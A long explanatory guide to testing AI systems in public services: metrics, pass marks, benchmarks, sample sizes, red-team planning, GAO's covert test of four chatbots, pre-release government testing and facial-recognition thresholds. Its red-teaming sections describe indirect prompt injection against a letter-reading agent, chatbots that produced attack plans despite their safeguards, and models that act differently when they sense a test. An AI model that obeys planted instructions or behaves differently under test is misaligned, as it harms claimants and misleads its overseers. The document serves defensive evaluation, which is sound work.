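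Reliability has at least two parts. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, suggests splitting a long answer into single statements and calculating two figures:

- precision = correct statements ÷ all statements in the answer
- completeness = correct statements ÷ all statements that a full answer needs

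If a claimant must send four documents and the chatbot correctly names three, precision is 100% and completeness is 75%. IMDA says a question-answering service may put precision first, because users can ask again. That seems wrong for a benefits office, since a claimant who has never heard of the fourth document won't ask about it.

The office's claims might look like this. The pass marks are only examples.

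| Guardrail | Measurable claim | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot answers from official guidance | Every statement matches current guidance, and no required document is missing | 90% of answers |
| It admits what the guidance doesn't cover | It says it doesn't know and gives the helpline number | 95% of such questions |
| It keeps other people's records private | No answer contains another claimant's details | No failures in 3,000 trials |
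| Its filters let lawful questions through | Questions that mention violence or self-harm get an answer or a phone number | 99% of such questions |

A chatbot that refused every question would pass the privacy test perfectly, which is why the office also needs the last row.

### Setting the pass mark before seeing results

A team that has already seen its results can usually find a standard that the system meets. IMDA therefore advises setting the standard before testing. The team may raise it afterwards if the harms turn out worse than expected, or lower it with a proper justification, such as a new safeguard later in the process. The International Network also recommends preregistration, in which the team writes and approves the test plan and a draft of the report before it starts working with the model.

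When no law sets a pass mark, IMDA suggests comparing the system with the people who do the job now, similar services, the underlying model or the previous version. For the benefits office, the comparison with staff is probably the most useful. If telephone advisers give complete answers 85% of the time, a chatbot that does so 90% of the time is an improvement, and a pass mark of 99% would keep it from the public for little reason. The office may first have to test its advisers using the same questions and grader.

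A percentage pass mark doesn't suit severe or irreversible harms, for which IMDA recommends "hard gates" that allow no known failures. Litmus, a testing service that GovTech runs for Singapore's agencies, uses both approaches. It has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, so a chatbot can pass with 80 unsafe responses. GovTech accepts this because most users are harmless and no system resists every clever attack. But a single failure on an issue such as harmful specialised advice requires investigation, whatever the overall score.

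### Whether an existing test will do

An agency would save a lot of work if it could use an existing benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a scoring method. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) examines whether suitable benchmarks exist for AI agents. It derives six criteria from seven theories about public administration, automation and the spread of innovations. Under these criteria, a benchmark should test meaningful tasks, link them into a process, use realistic material, cover public-sector work, and report both cost and fairness.

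Researchers searched for papers on agent benchmarks and found about 1,300. Two researchers labelled each of 54 sample papers by hand, and the team used these labels to refine the instructions for a language model that classified the rest. No benchmark met all the criteria. Of the papers, 20.7% reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness and 77.6% reported neither. Only eight benchmarks tested a linked process relevant to the public sector, in fields such as court administration, logistics and security.

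On the sample, the language model labelled 15.2% of papers as relevant to the public sector, while the human labellers chose 23.5%, so the model may have missed some relevant papers. The main finding still holds, because only one paper in the collection reported both cost and fairness, and the model agreed well with humans on those two criteria. The model could have misjudged at most a handful of benchmarks.

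The process criterion matters because, as Rystrøm and colleagues note, researchers studying past failures such as the Dutch benefits case often blame too much attention to the decision itself and too little to the steps before and after it. A benchmark that scored only whether an agent spotted an incorrect application would have missed the letter that didn't tell parents what to send.

General benchmarks can still help an agency choose a model to build on. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) describes how the City of Amsterdam compared 31 language models in Dutch. The city brought together nine internal experts, interviewed 18 staff who take part in choosing models, and surveyed 429 users of its staff chatbot. The experts rated inclusion highest, while the users cared most about quality and factual accuracy. Many of the staff interviewed couldn't tell what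 a benchmark score meant for their own project, so the city converted its quality scores into five simple levels.

The framework covers factuality, honesty, social bias, energy use, cost and openness about training data. The team added honesty after the experts said they could accept a model that failed to answer, as long as it admitted its limits. To measure honesty, the team had various language models generate Dutch prompts that a model should not simply answer, for example because they rest on a false premise or lack necessary information. The team then checked, filtered and corrected the prompts by hand, leaving 530. A model's score is the share of these prompts for which it acknowledges the problem.

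| Model | Factuality (0 to 1) | Honesty (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Mistral Medium 2505 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

GPT-5 had the highest factuality score and the lowest honesty score. The older GPT-4o scored 0.43 on honesty, and Mistral Small 24B scored 0.41 at about a tenth of GPT-4o's cost. No model was best on every measure, and higher-priced models were not less biased.

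An agency that looked only at factuality scores would have picked the model most likely to present a guess as fact. For a chatbot that looks up official guidance, the honesty score may matter more, because the guidance supplies the facts and the model has to detect when they are missing. But the honesty test should never be used alone, since a model that always answered "I don't know" would score very well on it.

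The team switched off the models' extended reasoning or set it as low as possible, so the scores may not hold for a service that leaves it on. Vendors have also released stronger models since, so the city's method will stay useful longer than its ranking. Samson and colleagues recommend the ranking only for drawing up a shortlist. They did not test safety or how well models answer from the city's own documents.

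### Building a test set that resembles real use

The benefits office therefore has to write most of its own test questions. The best source is what claimants already ask by phone, letter and web search, once staff have removed personal details. Claimants misspell words, leave out important facts and ask about two problems at once. Tidy multiple-choice questions would be a poor measure of how the chatbot handles such questions.

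IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wide one, with additional rare cases when the stakes are higher. Suitable data can be hard to find. *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), from AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean body that develops AI tests, includes the lesson "Don't expect test data to be fit for purpose". A language model can generate extra questions from a small set of real ones, but benefits advisers should check that people would ask them.

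The office must also keep the questions it uses to improve the chatbot separate from those it uses for the final score. If staff rewrite the system instructions until the chatbot passes 200 questions, its score on those 200 doesn't show how well it will answer others. The International Network calls using the same questions for both purposes one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test.

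With 200 questions, that leaves only 40 to 60 for the final test, which is too few to show that a serious failure is rare. The office should first decide how many questions it needs for the final test, then see how many are left for tuning. The network also accepts that the number of questions matters more than the percentages.

### Choosing and checking the grader

A simple program can grade answers that have one correct form, such as a date or "yes", but it will fail correct answers that are worded differently. Human experts can judge almost anything, but at two minutes an answer, 3,000 answers take 100 hours. Many teams therefore use a second language model as the judge. IMDA warns that such judges can be inconsistent and may score longer answers higher, and it advises having people review a sample.

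The check has to cover each claim separately. When Rystrøm and colleagues compared their language model's labels with human ones, on a scale where zero is the agreement expected by chance, agreement was 100% on whether a paper reported cost but only 29% on whether its tasks formed a process. Similarly, a grader that reliably spots a phone number may fail to notice that a document is missing. The human labellers also agreed with each other only moderately on fairness, at 48%. If two benefits advisers disagree that often about what a complete answer is, the office needs to define it more clearly before trying to improve the grader.

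If the chatbot is usually right, a random sample of its answers will contain too few mistakes to test the grader. The office should include answers to which its advisers have deliberately added errors, for example by deleting one document from the list, and count how many the grader flags. Amsterdam's team compared its judges with human annotators and chose a panel of three models, which agreed most closely with the humans.

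### Running the test, with or without access to the model

The office should start with a small trial to catch broken software before paying for the full run. It should then record the model version, the company hosting it, the settings, the system instructions, and every question and answer. Answers can vary even when the randomness setting is zero, so the office should ask at least some questions several times. Staff should also read a sample of the conversations, especially the failures, because a low score may reflect a formatting error and a high score may come from a chatbot that found the answer key.

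An office can do all of this without the vendor's code or weights, by sending questions to the finished service and grading the answers. In a pilot, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) tested applications this way through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. The free tool in AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* needs little more than the service's address and an access key.

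The office should test the whole service, with the same instructions, documents and filters it will have when the public uses it, because a vendor's published scores usually cover only the model. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that matched 17 organisations using AI with 16 testing firms. Part of the reason for the pilot was that connecting a model to an organisation's data and software creates more places for things to go wrong.

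If the service fails, the office can investigate the cause by asking the vendor to turn off one filter, then repeating the same questions and comparing the results. It can also check whether the software retrieved the right page of guidance, because a correct answer from the wrong page may be luck.

Testing from outside has drawbacks, however:

- The hosting company may run a compressed version of the model that behaves differently from the one the vendor advertises. The office should test through the same host that it will use after launch.
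- The vendor may change the model during the test. Asking the same 50 questions at the start and the end would reveal a large change, though perhaps not a small one.
- The vendor may be able to see the questions. The contract should forbid training on them, and the office should save the final set for the last run.
- Outputs alone can't rule out bad behaviour that appears only in circumstances nobody tried.

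Deliberate attacks on the system, and comparisons between groups of claimants, need test sets of their own.

### How many trials are enough

If the office runs 300 privacy trials and sees no leak, reporting a failure rate of zero would be misleading, because a rare failure could easily not show up in that many trials.

If the true failure rate is p, each trial has a probability of 1 − p of being clean. The probability that n independent trials are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5%:

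(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper limit with 95% confidence. If the true rate were above that limit, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty.

| Trials with no failure | True failure rate may still be about | Failures in a million uses |
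|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | up to 50,000 |
| 300 | 1% | up to 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | up to 100 |

GOV.UK Chat answered about 15,000 questions in its first seven weeks. At that volume, a 1% failure rate would mean 150 failures, and a 0.1% rate would mean 15. Running 3,000 test questions one after another, at its average of 10.7 seconds per answer, would take about nine hours, which is little work compared with grading the answers.

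Published studies use slightly different formulas for the upper limit on a failure rate. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a study of advice from language models, gives a limit of 5.6% for a model with no failures in 65 answers, where the rule of three gives 4.6%. Either limit is much less misleading than reporting zero, as some standard software does. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that two common methods give a range from zero to zero when every observed value is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual bell-curve error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

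The numbers in official guidance can be wrong too. IMDA says that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts. With that failure rate, 10,000 prompts have only a 63% chance of producing at least one failure, and raising the chance to 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions are closer to ten trials than to 300, and asking one question 300 times shows only how much the answer to that question varies. NIST's report AI 800-3 draws a related distinction between a model's score on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy on all questions of that kind. The office cares about the broader accuracy, and the estimate of it is always less certain.

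A grader that misses leaks also weakens the result. If it catches only 80% of them, 3,000 apparently clean trials support a limit of 0.125% instead of 0.1%.

Requiring zero leaks can also fail a good system. A chatbot with a true leak rate of 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, would complete 3,000 trials without a leak only about 22% of the time. The office could instead plan about 4,750 trials and allow one leak, which supports the same limit and raises the chance of passing to about 31%. It has to choose the plan before testing starts, because a team that keeps adding trials after each failure until the results look acceptable will eventually pass almost any system. If a trial does reveal someone's records, the office should fix the cause and test again, even if the plan allowed one leak.

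### What the UK framework asks for at each stage

These steps need a place in the project's timetable. Boban's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (2025) gives them one by dividing the work into seven stages. It comes from the British government's testing community, a network of test specialists across departments.

| Stage | What the team should produce |
|---|---|
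| Planning and design | A list of risks, an impact assessment, the legal requirements, and target values for accuracy, errors and speed |
| Data collection | Measures of missing data, errors and imbalance, plus a record of where the data came from |
| Model development | Results on data the model did not learn from, early fairness figures, and a description of the model |
| Validation and verification | Test results for each quality, feedback from trial users, a list of defects, and a recommendation to proceed or not |
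| Operational readiness | Proof that staff can override the system, stop it and reverse its decisions |
| Deployment | A final check of the whole service in its live setting, and a record of who approved it |
| Monitoring | Regular retests, incident reports and, eventually, a plan for retirement |

The framework also groups the tests into nine modules, such as data checks, fairness, resistance to attack and trials with users. Teams do more of them for riskier systems.

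Having teams set their targets at the planning stage seems especially useful, because no one has results to defend yet. So does having testers recommend whether to launch while a governance board decides, because someone must then take responsibility for ignoring a bad report. The suggested measures for the readiness stage also include how long staff take to shut the system down completely. Accuracy tests omit this measure, which shows an agency whether its fail-safe works in practice.

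The framework is voluntary, and Boban calls it "not a checklist or a rigid standard". It gives sample targets but lets each department set its own, so a department could follow every stage and still choose targets that are easy to meet. A department that buys a finished model can't do the development stage itself, so it should ask the vendor for evidence from that stage and rely more on its own validation.

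NIST is working on comparable guidance for the United States. In January 2026 it published a draft on automated benchmark tests, described in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In August it published a broader draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals.

### How good results can mislead

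A model's training data may include the test questions. Suppose a model would normally answer 70% of a 200-question test correctly, but it has memorised the answers to 80 of the questions. It will get those 80 right and about 84 of the other 120, for a score of 82%. It won't have memorised the answers to claimants' questions, so it will answer only about 70% of them correctly. Keeping the test questions private is the simplest defence. NIST started an evaluation programme in July 2026 that uses hidden test data, but PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that it will first cover models that work with images as well as text.

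A model may also behave differently when something in the question suggests that it is being tested. The International Network warns that a model can react to such clues without mentioning them, so a transcript that doesn't mention them doesn't show that the model missed them. Questions copied from real correspondence contain fewer such clues than invented ones.

Translated test sets cause subtler errors. Amsterdam had no good Dutch test of factual knowledge, so Samson and colleagues had GPT-4o translate three English ones. GPT-4o may have introduced mistakes or a style that suits OpenAI's models, although two Mistral models still beat it on these tests. Even a perfect translation would test little knowledge of Dutch schools, law or public services, because the questions were written for English speakers. A benefits office should have staff write questions in each language its claimants use,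 even if that means a smaller set.

An average score can hide the most serious errors. A chatbot that answers 980 of 1,000 questions correctly scores 98%, but if all 20 mistakes fall among 40 questions from people about to lose their homes, half of those people get a wrong answer. The office should report results separately for each kind of question and apply its hard gates to the serious ones. It should also include enough questions in each serious category, since a chatbot that answers all 40 correctly could still have a failure rate of about 7%.

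Finally, an agency may not be ready to use a system even if the system passes every test. Legara and colleagues describe a Philippine tool that estimates young pupils' body measurements from photographs, so that schools can refer children who may need help. The team collected its first data and built an early model within two months, but needed over six more months to get approval and access to collect data at more schools. The tool has since reached about a dozen schools. A wider rollout depends on better data, legal arrangements for sharing it, and people schools can refer the children to.

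Legara and colleagues propose checking five things besides the model: whether the tool fits the agency's approvals and daily work, whether the agency can get the data, whether qualified staff can review the results, whether there is money for maintenance, and whether the legal basis is clear. The answers can justify a limited pilot when the test scores alone would suggest a full launch. The approach is based on two cases from one school system, so it is more a sensible list of questions than a proven method. An easy first check for the benefits office would be to call the helpline number its chatbot gives out and time how long an adviser takes to answer.

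## Testing against deliberate misuse and hostile inputs

A low failure rate among ordinary users doesn't reliably predict how well a benefits office's chatbot will withstand an attacker. A claimant who gets a poor answer may phone the helpline instead, but an attacker will reword the request and try again. Red teaming measures resistance to attack more directly, because the testers act as attackers.

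### How persistence changes the odds

If each attempt to get past a guardrail succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
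| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A guardrail that fails a tenth as often withstands about ten times as many attempts before it fails. The extra attempts may not take an attacker long, because a program can send the requests. At GOV.UK Chat's average of 10.7 seconds per answer, 1,000 consecutive attempts would take about three hours.

Real attempts are rarely independent. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every attack works once in 100 tries, or that one attack in 100 works every time. In the second case, repeating a failed attack achieves nothing, but whoever finds the working one can post it online for others to use. Attackers also learn from refusals, so their later attempts may be better than their first. Testers should report the success rate of each attack separately and state how many attempts they made.

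The office can also limit attempts. If it suspends an account after five blocked requests, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 5% chance per account, though using 20 accounts brings the overall chance back to 63%. Suspension can also lock out someone whose lawful question repeatedly triggers a filter, so a public service should pass that person to an adviser instead.

### Planning a red-team exercise

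The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* for the companies that develop them. An agency can adapt its five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and whom they must stop.
2. Describe the safeguards and how they should work together.
3. Collect evidence on whether they are strong enough.
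4. Plan how to reassess them after launch.
5. Justify in writing why the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The first step needs the most thought. If the benefits office also runs an AI agent that reads claimants' letters and updates their files, the office might plan for three kinds of attacker, with effort limits like these.

| Attacker | Access | Harm to test for | Effort allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
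| Member of the public | The chat window | The chatbot reveals another claimant's details | 40 hours, ten accounts, 2,000 attempts |
| Insider | Staff screens and logs | A clerk reads files outside their caseload, or loosens a filter unnoticed | One week with an ordinary clerk's permissions |
| Author of a document | A letter that the agent reads | The agent changes a record because the letter tells it to | 200 letters, with revisions after each failure |

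The effort put into testing should match what an attacker stands to gain. Someone who wants an embarrassing screenshot may give up after ten minutes, but a gang that wants thousands of bank details may work for weeks. Ten minutes of testing would be a poor check on a payment system, because criminals may go to considerable trouble to defraud one, as the ring behind the Dutch subsidy fraud did.

The office also has to decide what counts as harm before the exercise starts. Otherwise testers may list many rude responses without finding out whether they could have reached a claimant's records. Testing on a separate copy of the system filled with invented claimants makes a leak easy to recognise and exposes no real claimant. The copy's separation also needs checking. After incidents during outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees with testers on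 scope, isolation, internet access and lowered safeguards.

In comments on draft US guidance, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) recommended that red teams include subject experts, learn the common ways around safeguards, and work in realistic deployment settings. For the benefits office, the experts would include a fraud investigator and an adviser who knows which mistakes cost claimants money.

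Testers can often find more weaknesses per hour if they have more access than a real attacker would. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, the company disabled some of them so the testers could probe separate parts of the system. The benefits office could do the same with its filters to learn whether one of them provides nearly all the protection. The office still needs to run a final test with all protections switched on.

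UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* connects such results to a decision about release. In its example, a developer estimates how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, then uses a model of would-be attackers to estimate how much misuse that effort would prevent. The estimate of effort is fairly reliable because testers can record their hours, but estimates of how many people would give up are much less reliable, since few attackers explain why they stopped. An agency can still use a minimum level of effort as its pass mark.

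### Retesting after a fix

After engineers block a prompt that got past the guardrails, repeating it shows only that they blocked that prompt. Testers should also try new variations that the engineers haven't seen, and ask lawful questions on the same subject to check that the fix doesn't turn away honest claimants.

A small retest can make a fix look more effective than it is. Suppose an attack worked 12 times in 50 before the fix and fails 50 times in a row afterwards. By the rule of three, its true success rate could still be about 6%, and at that rate someone who tried it 20 times would have a 71% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that someone making 100 attempts has less than a 10% chance of succeeding, the office would need a rate of about 0.1% per attempt, which takes roughly 2,850 trials without a success. That many trials is practical only if a program runs them.

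UK AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds. UK AISI probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, and UK AISI tried again. Repeated testing improves the product, but engineers may grow used to one team's habits, so a different team should probably do the last round.

A passing test result also goes out of date. In its early lessons from testing models, UK AISI warned that outsiders may later find new ways around safeguards. The office should retest when that happens, and whenever it changes the model, the agent's permissions or the documents the agent reads. Retesting is difficult for agencies that buy AI as a continuing service. US officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that early testing and continuous evaluation were among the challenges of buying AI.

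### Hostile text aimed at agents

An attacker without an account can still target an AI agent that reads letters by putting instructions in a letter. A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it works on as text, so it may follow a sentence in a document as if it were an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attack can cause harm even if the attacker never sees the agent's reply, for example by making the agent change a file.

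In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, published tests of an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The agent did office tasks in a simulated workplace where some of the material contained hostile instructions. The strongest attack from an existing public test set succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack that red-teamers developed for that agent succeeded 81% of the time. An agency that ran only the public test would have greatly underestimated how often an attack could succeed.

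The institute also found that when testers repeated their attacks 25 times, the average success rate across several harmful tasks rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The smaller rise suggests that the agent nearly always resisted some of the attacks, even when repeated. These percentages come from one old model and should not be used as estimates for current agents, but they support reporting each harmful task separately.

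The benefits office could test its agent by adding letters that contain planted instructions to a batch of ordinary ones. The office should count how often the agent obeys a planted instruction and how often it still handles the claim correctly. An agent that set aside every letter containing an instruction would be safe from this attack, but it would also set aside letters from honest claimants, who write things like "please ignore my last letter and use these figures".

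Narrow permissions limit the damage from a successful attack, so the office should test them as carefully as it tests the model.

### The GAO test of four commercial chatbots

On 18 November 2026, GAO released the results of tests it ran on commercial chatbots that spring without the developers' knowledge. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), investigators chose the four most used platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok). They randomly assigned two to a scenario about an explosive attack on people and the other two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid.

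In *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) reports that investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They planned to test each platform until it produced potentially feasible information, or stop after 24 working hours if it did not. Every platform produced such information in less than 12 hours.

Safeguards on all four platforms activated at some point, refusing requests, removing content or suspending an account. But each platform also produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. The information wasn't new, but GAO says the platforms combined it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months.

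GAO checked parts of the plans with experts and through site visits, but did not build or attack anything. The plans had mistakes, including one that put roads in the wrong place, according to Mascaro (2026) in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. Such an error offers limited reassurance because an attacker might notice and correct it.

OpenAI's review of ChatGPT's responses illustrates why the average is misleading. The company found that three of 325 responses fell short of its current policy, as Brinsa reports from OpenAI's letter to GAO. This failure rate of 0.9% is close to the 1% in the calculation above. ChatGPT would have scored over 99% if each answer were graded separately, yet GAO still got the information it was looking for.

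Kevin Walsh of GAO called the results evidence that these products "are not fully in the control of the companies" that run them, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The testers succeeded in all four tests, which supports his conclusion, but four tests are too few to estimate precisely how often such testers would succeed. Even if the tests were a random sample from one population, the result would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 47%.

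The exercise also doesn't support a ranking of the companies, because GAO tested each platform once, in only one scenario, and identified them only by letter. FedScoop reports that Anthropic disputed the comparison between models. All four tests used AI, so the results don't show how long the same investigators would have taken with a search engine.

All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. That may well be true, but only a retest could show whether the improvements would have stopped the investigators. According to Mascaro, Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study and will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, plans an early hearing on AI risks when the new Congress meets in January.

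GAO tested consumer products, not government services. A benefits chatbot that answers only from official guidance should be harder to misuse for help with weapons, and GAO didn't test for its more likely failures, such as leaking a claimant's address. An agency that uses one of these four models has good reason to run its own red team, but it can't infer its own service's failure rate from GAO's results.

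### Testing a model before its release

Governments also test some models before the public can use them. In the United States, executive order 14409, which President Trump issued on 2 June 2026, created a voluntary testing process. The National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". According to *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), participating developers are asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "trusted partners", which include critical infrastructure firms. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the purpose as finding flaws early enough for developers to repair them before public release.

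UK AISI, for example, tested safeguards as well as capabilities by agreement with OpenAI. Testing before release can show whether a model has a dangerous ability while the developer can still delay the release or retrain the model. Government testers may also have secret knowledge of weapons or hacking that a benefits office will never have.

But these testers can't know what each future customer will connect to the model. A model that performs well on a hacking benchmark could still follow an instruction in a claimant's letter. CDT similarly warned in 2024 that developers' risk assessments and guardrails may not apply to products that others build on their models.

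A test of the finished system covers the agency's own instructions, documents, filters and permissions. It can show whether a member of the public can access another person's file and whether staff notice the attempt. It can't rule out dangerous abilities in the model that the agency's testers don't know how to bring out, and it gives little information about the same model in another product.

An agency therefore needs evidence from both stages. It should ask the vendor which version the government tested, for which harms, and with which safeguards switched on. If the vendor says only that the model "passed", the agency has learned very little. techUK (2024), a British technology trade association, noted that UK AISI does not intend its evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

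### How much to publish

Publishing the attacks used in tests helps attackers, and a developer that knows the test questions can train a model to pass them without making it safer. techUK reports that UK AISI keeps its methods confidential to prevent such manipulation but publishes selected results.

The American process is harder to check. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reports that many of its details remain confidential. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because the order has none.

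The proposal is workable because the research centres could work with classified material and don't depend on developers for money. But they do depend on government sponsors, so they would be better placed to catch technical errors than to expose politically awkward ones. GAO or a congressional committee could check for politically awkward errors if it had access to the full results.

Most of what the public needs to know would not help an attacker. An agency can publish which kinds of attackers its testers imitated, how many hours and attempts they had, how many attacks succeeded at each level of harm, which version they tested, and whether a retest confirmed the fixes. It can withhold the prompts used in the attacks and any weakness it hasn't repaired.

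GAO's exercise came fairly close to this. GAO published its scenarios, time limits and results but withheld the prompts. Withholding the companies' names was reasonable too, because readers would have treated a table of named companies as a ranking. But agencies that buy these products need to know which findings concern their own supplier, and GAO could tell them in confidence.

The case for openness about test results is stronger for a benefits chatbot than for a test of hacking skills. The chatbot's results contain fewer secrets, and claimants who distrust the office's security cannot get their benefits elsewhere.

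## Setting the alarm threshold in systems that identify people

A system that looks for wanted people makes mistakes even when nobody attacks it, and the agency that runs it can set the alarm threshold to choose which kind of mistake is more common. Face-matching software turns each face into a set of numbers, scores how similar each pair of faces is, and raises an alarm if the score is above the threshold.

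### What one setting does to 100,000 people

Suppose police cameras scan 100,000 passers-by, 10 of whom are on a watchlist. At a low threshold, the system detects 90% of the people on the list and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. At a high threshold, it detects 80% and wrongly flags 0.01%.

| Threshold | Wanted people found | Wanted people missed | Others wrongly flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
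|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 9 | 1 | about 100 | 8% |
| Strict | 8 | 2 | about 10 | 44% |

The loose setting finds one more wanted person and flags about 90 more innocent people. Whether that is worth it depends on who is on the list and what happens after an alarm. It may be worth it if the list names people planning a bombing and an officer can dismiss most false alarms by comparing two photographs. It probably isn't if the list names people with unpaid fines and each alarm leads to half an hour of questioning.

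A false-alarm rate of 0.1% sounds tiny, yet 11 out of 12 alarms at that setting are wrong. The reason is the base rate. Innocent passers-by outnumber wanted ones by about 10,000 to one, so a very small share of the innocent is still a larger group than all the wanted people together. When wanted people are rare, a good approximation is:

correct alarms per false alarm ≈ base rate × detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate

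For the loose setting, this is 0.0001 × 0.9 ÷ 0.001 = 0.09, or nine correct alarms for every 100 false ones. The next table keeps the software and both thresholds the same and changes only the number of wanted people in the crowd.

| Wanted people among 100,000 | Correct alarms, loose | Correct alarms, strict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 7% |
| 10 | 8% | 44% |
| 100 | 47% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 99% |

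Police can therefore make alarms more reliable without changing the software, by putting cameras where they have good reason to expect people on the watchlist. A longer watchlist can make alarms less reliable, because doubling the list roughly doubles the false alarms, even if none of the added people come to the area.

A six-month trial in Croydon, south London, gives a rough idea of a real base rate. More than 470,000 people passed cameras on lampposts and similar structures, and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about 37 arrests per 100,000 people. The number of wanted people who passed could have been higher, since the cameras miss some.

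### The test on London and Cardiff streets

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested NeoFace, the live facial recognition system from the Japanese company NEC that the Metropolitan Police in London and South Wales Police were using. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes the test's design and results.

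In July and August 2022, 405 volunteers walked through the crowds at five real police deployments. Most were extras from acting agencies, and some were police cadets. They weren't on the police watchlists, so they didn't disrupt the deployments. NPL later replayed the video against its own list of about 178,000 custody photographs. To measure detection, it added the volunteers' photographs to the list and counted how often the system recognised them. To measure false alarms, it left their photographs out, so that any match to a volunteer had to be wrong. Each measure used about 4,000 walks past the cameras.

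NPL used such a long list because an ordinary one would have produced too few false alarms to study. It then scaled the results down. A list of 10,000 photographs, close to the size the Metropolitan Police used, should produce about one eighteenth as many false alarms.

| Threshold | Detected | False alarms, 178,000 photographs | Estimated false alarms, 10,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | none | under 0.004% |
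| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 0.004% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% |

Operators can also change how clear a face must be before the software compares it. When NPL relaxed this setting for the London videos, detection at the default threshold of 0.60 rose from 85% to 89%. The estimated false-alarm rate rose to 0.017%, or about one person in 6,000. On the busiest day, when about 38,000 people walked past, that rate would have produced about six false alarms. At the same rate, the Croydon trial would have produced about 80, but the cameras there may have had a different list and settings.

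The lowest false-alarm figures are less certain than they look. With no false alarm in 4,000 walks, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.075% for the long list, or about 0.004% for the shorter one, which agrees with NPL's estimate. But the volunteers made about ten walks each, and someone who resembles a person on the list may set off the alarm every time. At a threshold of 0.62, one volunteer caused both false alarms. If each volunteer counts as a single trial, the limit is about ten times higher.

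The detection rates are probably optimistic too. NPL asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the cameras, and a wanted person who keeps their head down would be harder to find. All five days were also bright and sunny. Detection fell from 91% to 85% when the street was crowded, apparently because taller people hid shorter ones.

Mansfield found no statistically significant difference in detection between men and women or between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.60. False alarms became clearly unequal at lower thresholds. At 0.56, the system wrongly matched 33 volunteers, of whom 22 were Black, although Black volunteers made 29% of the walks. Mansfield therefore recommends a threshold of 0.60 or higher where possible.

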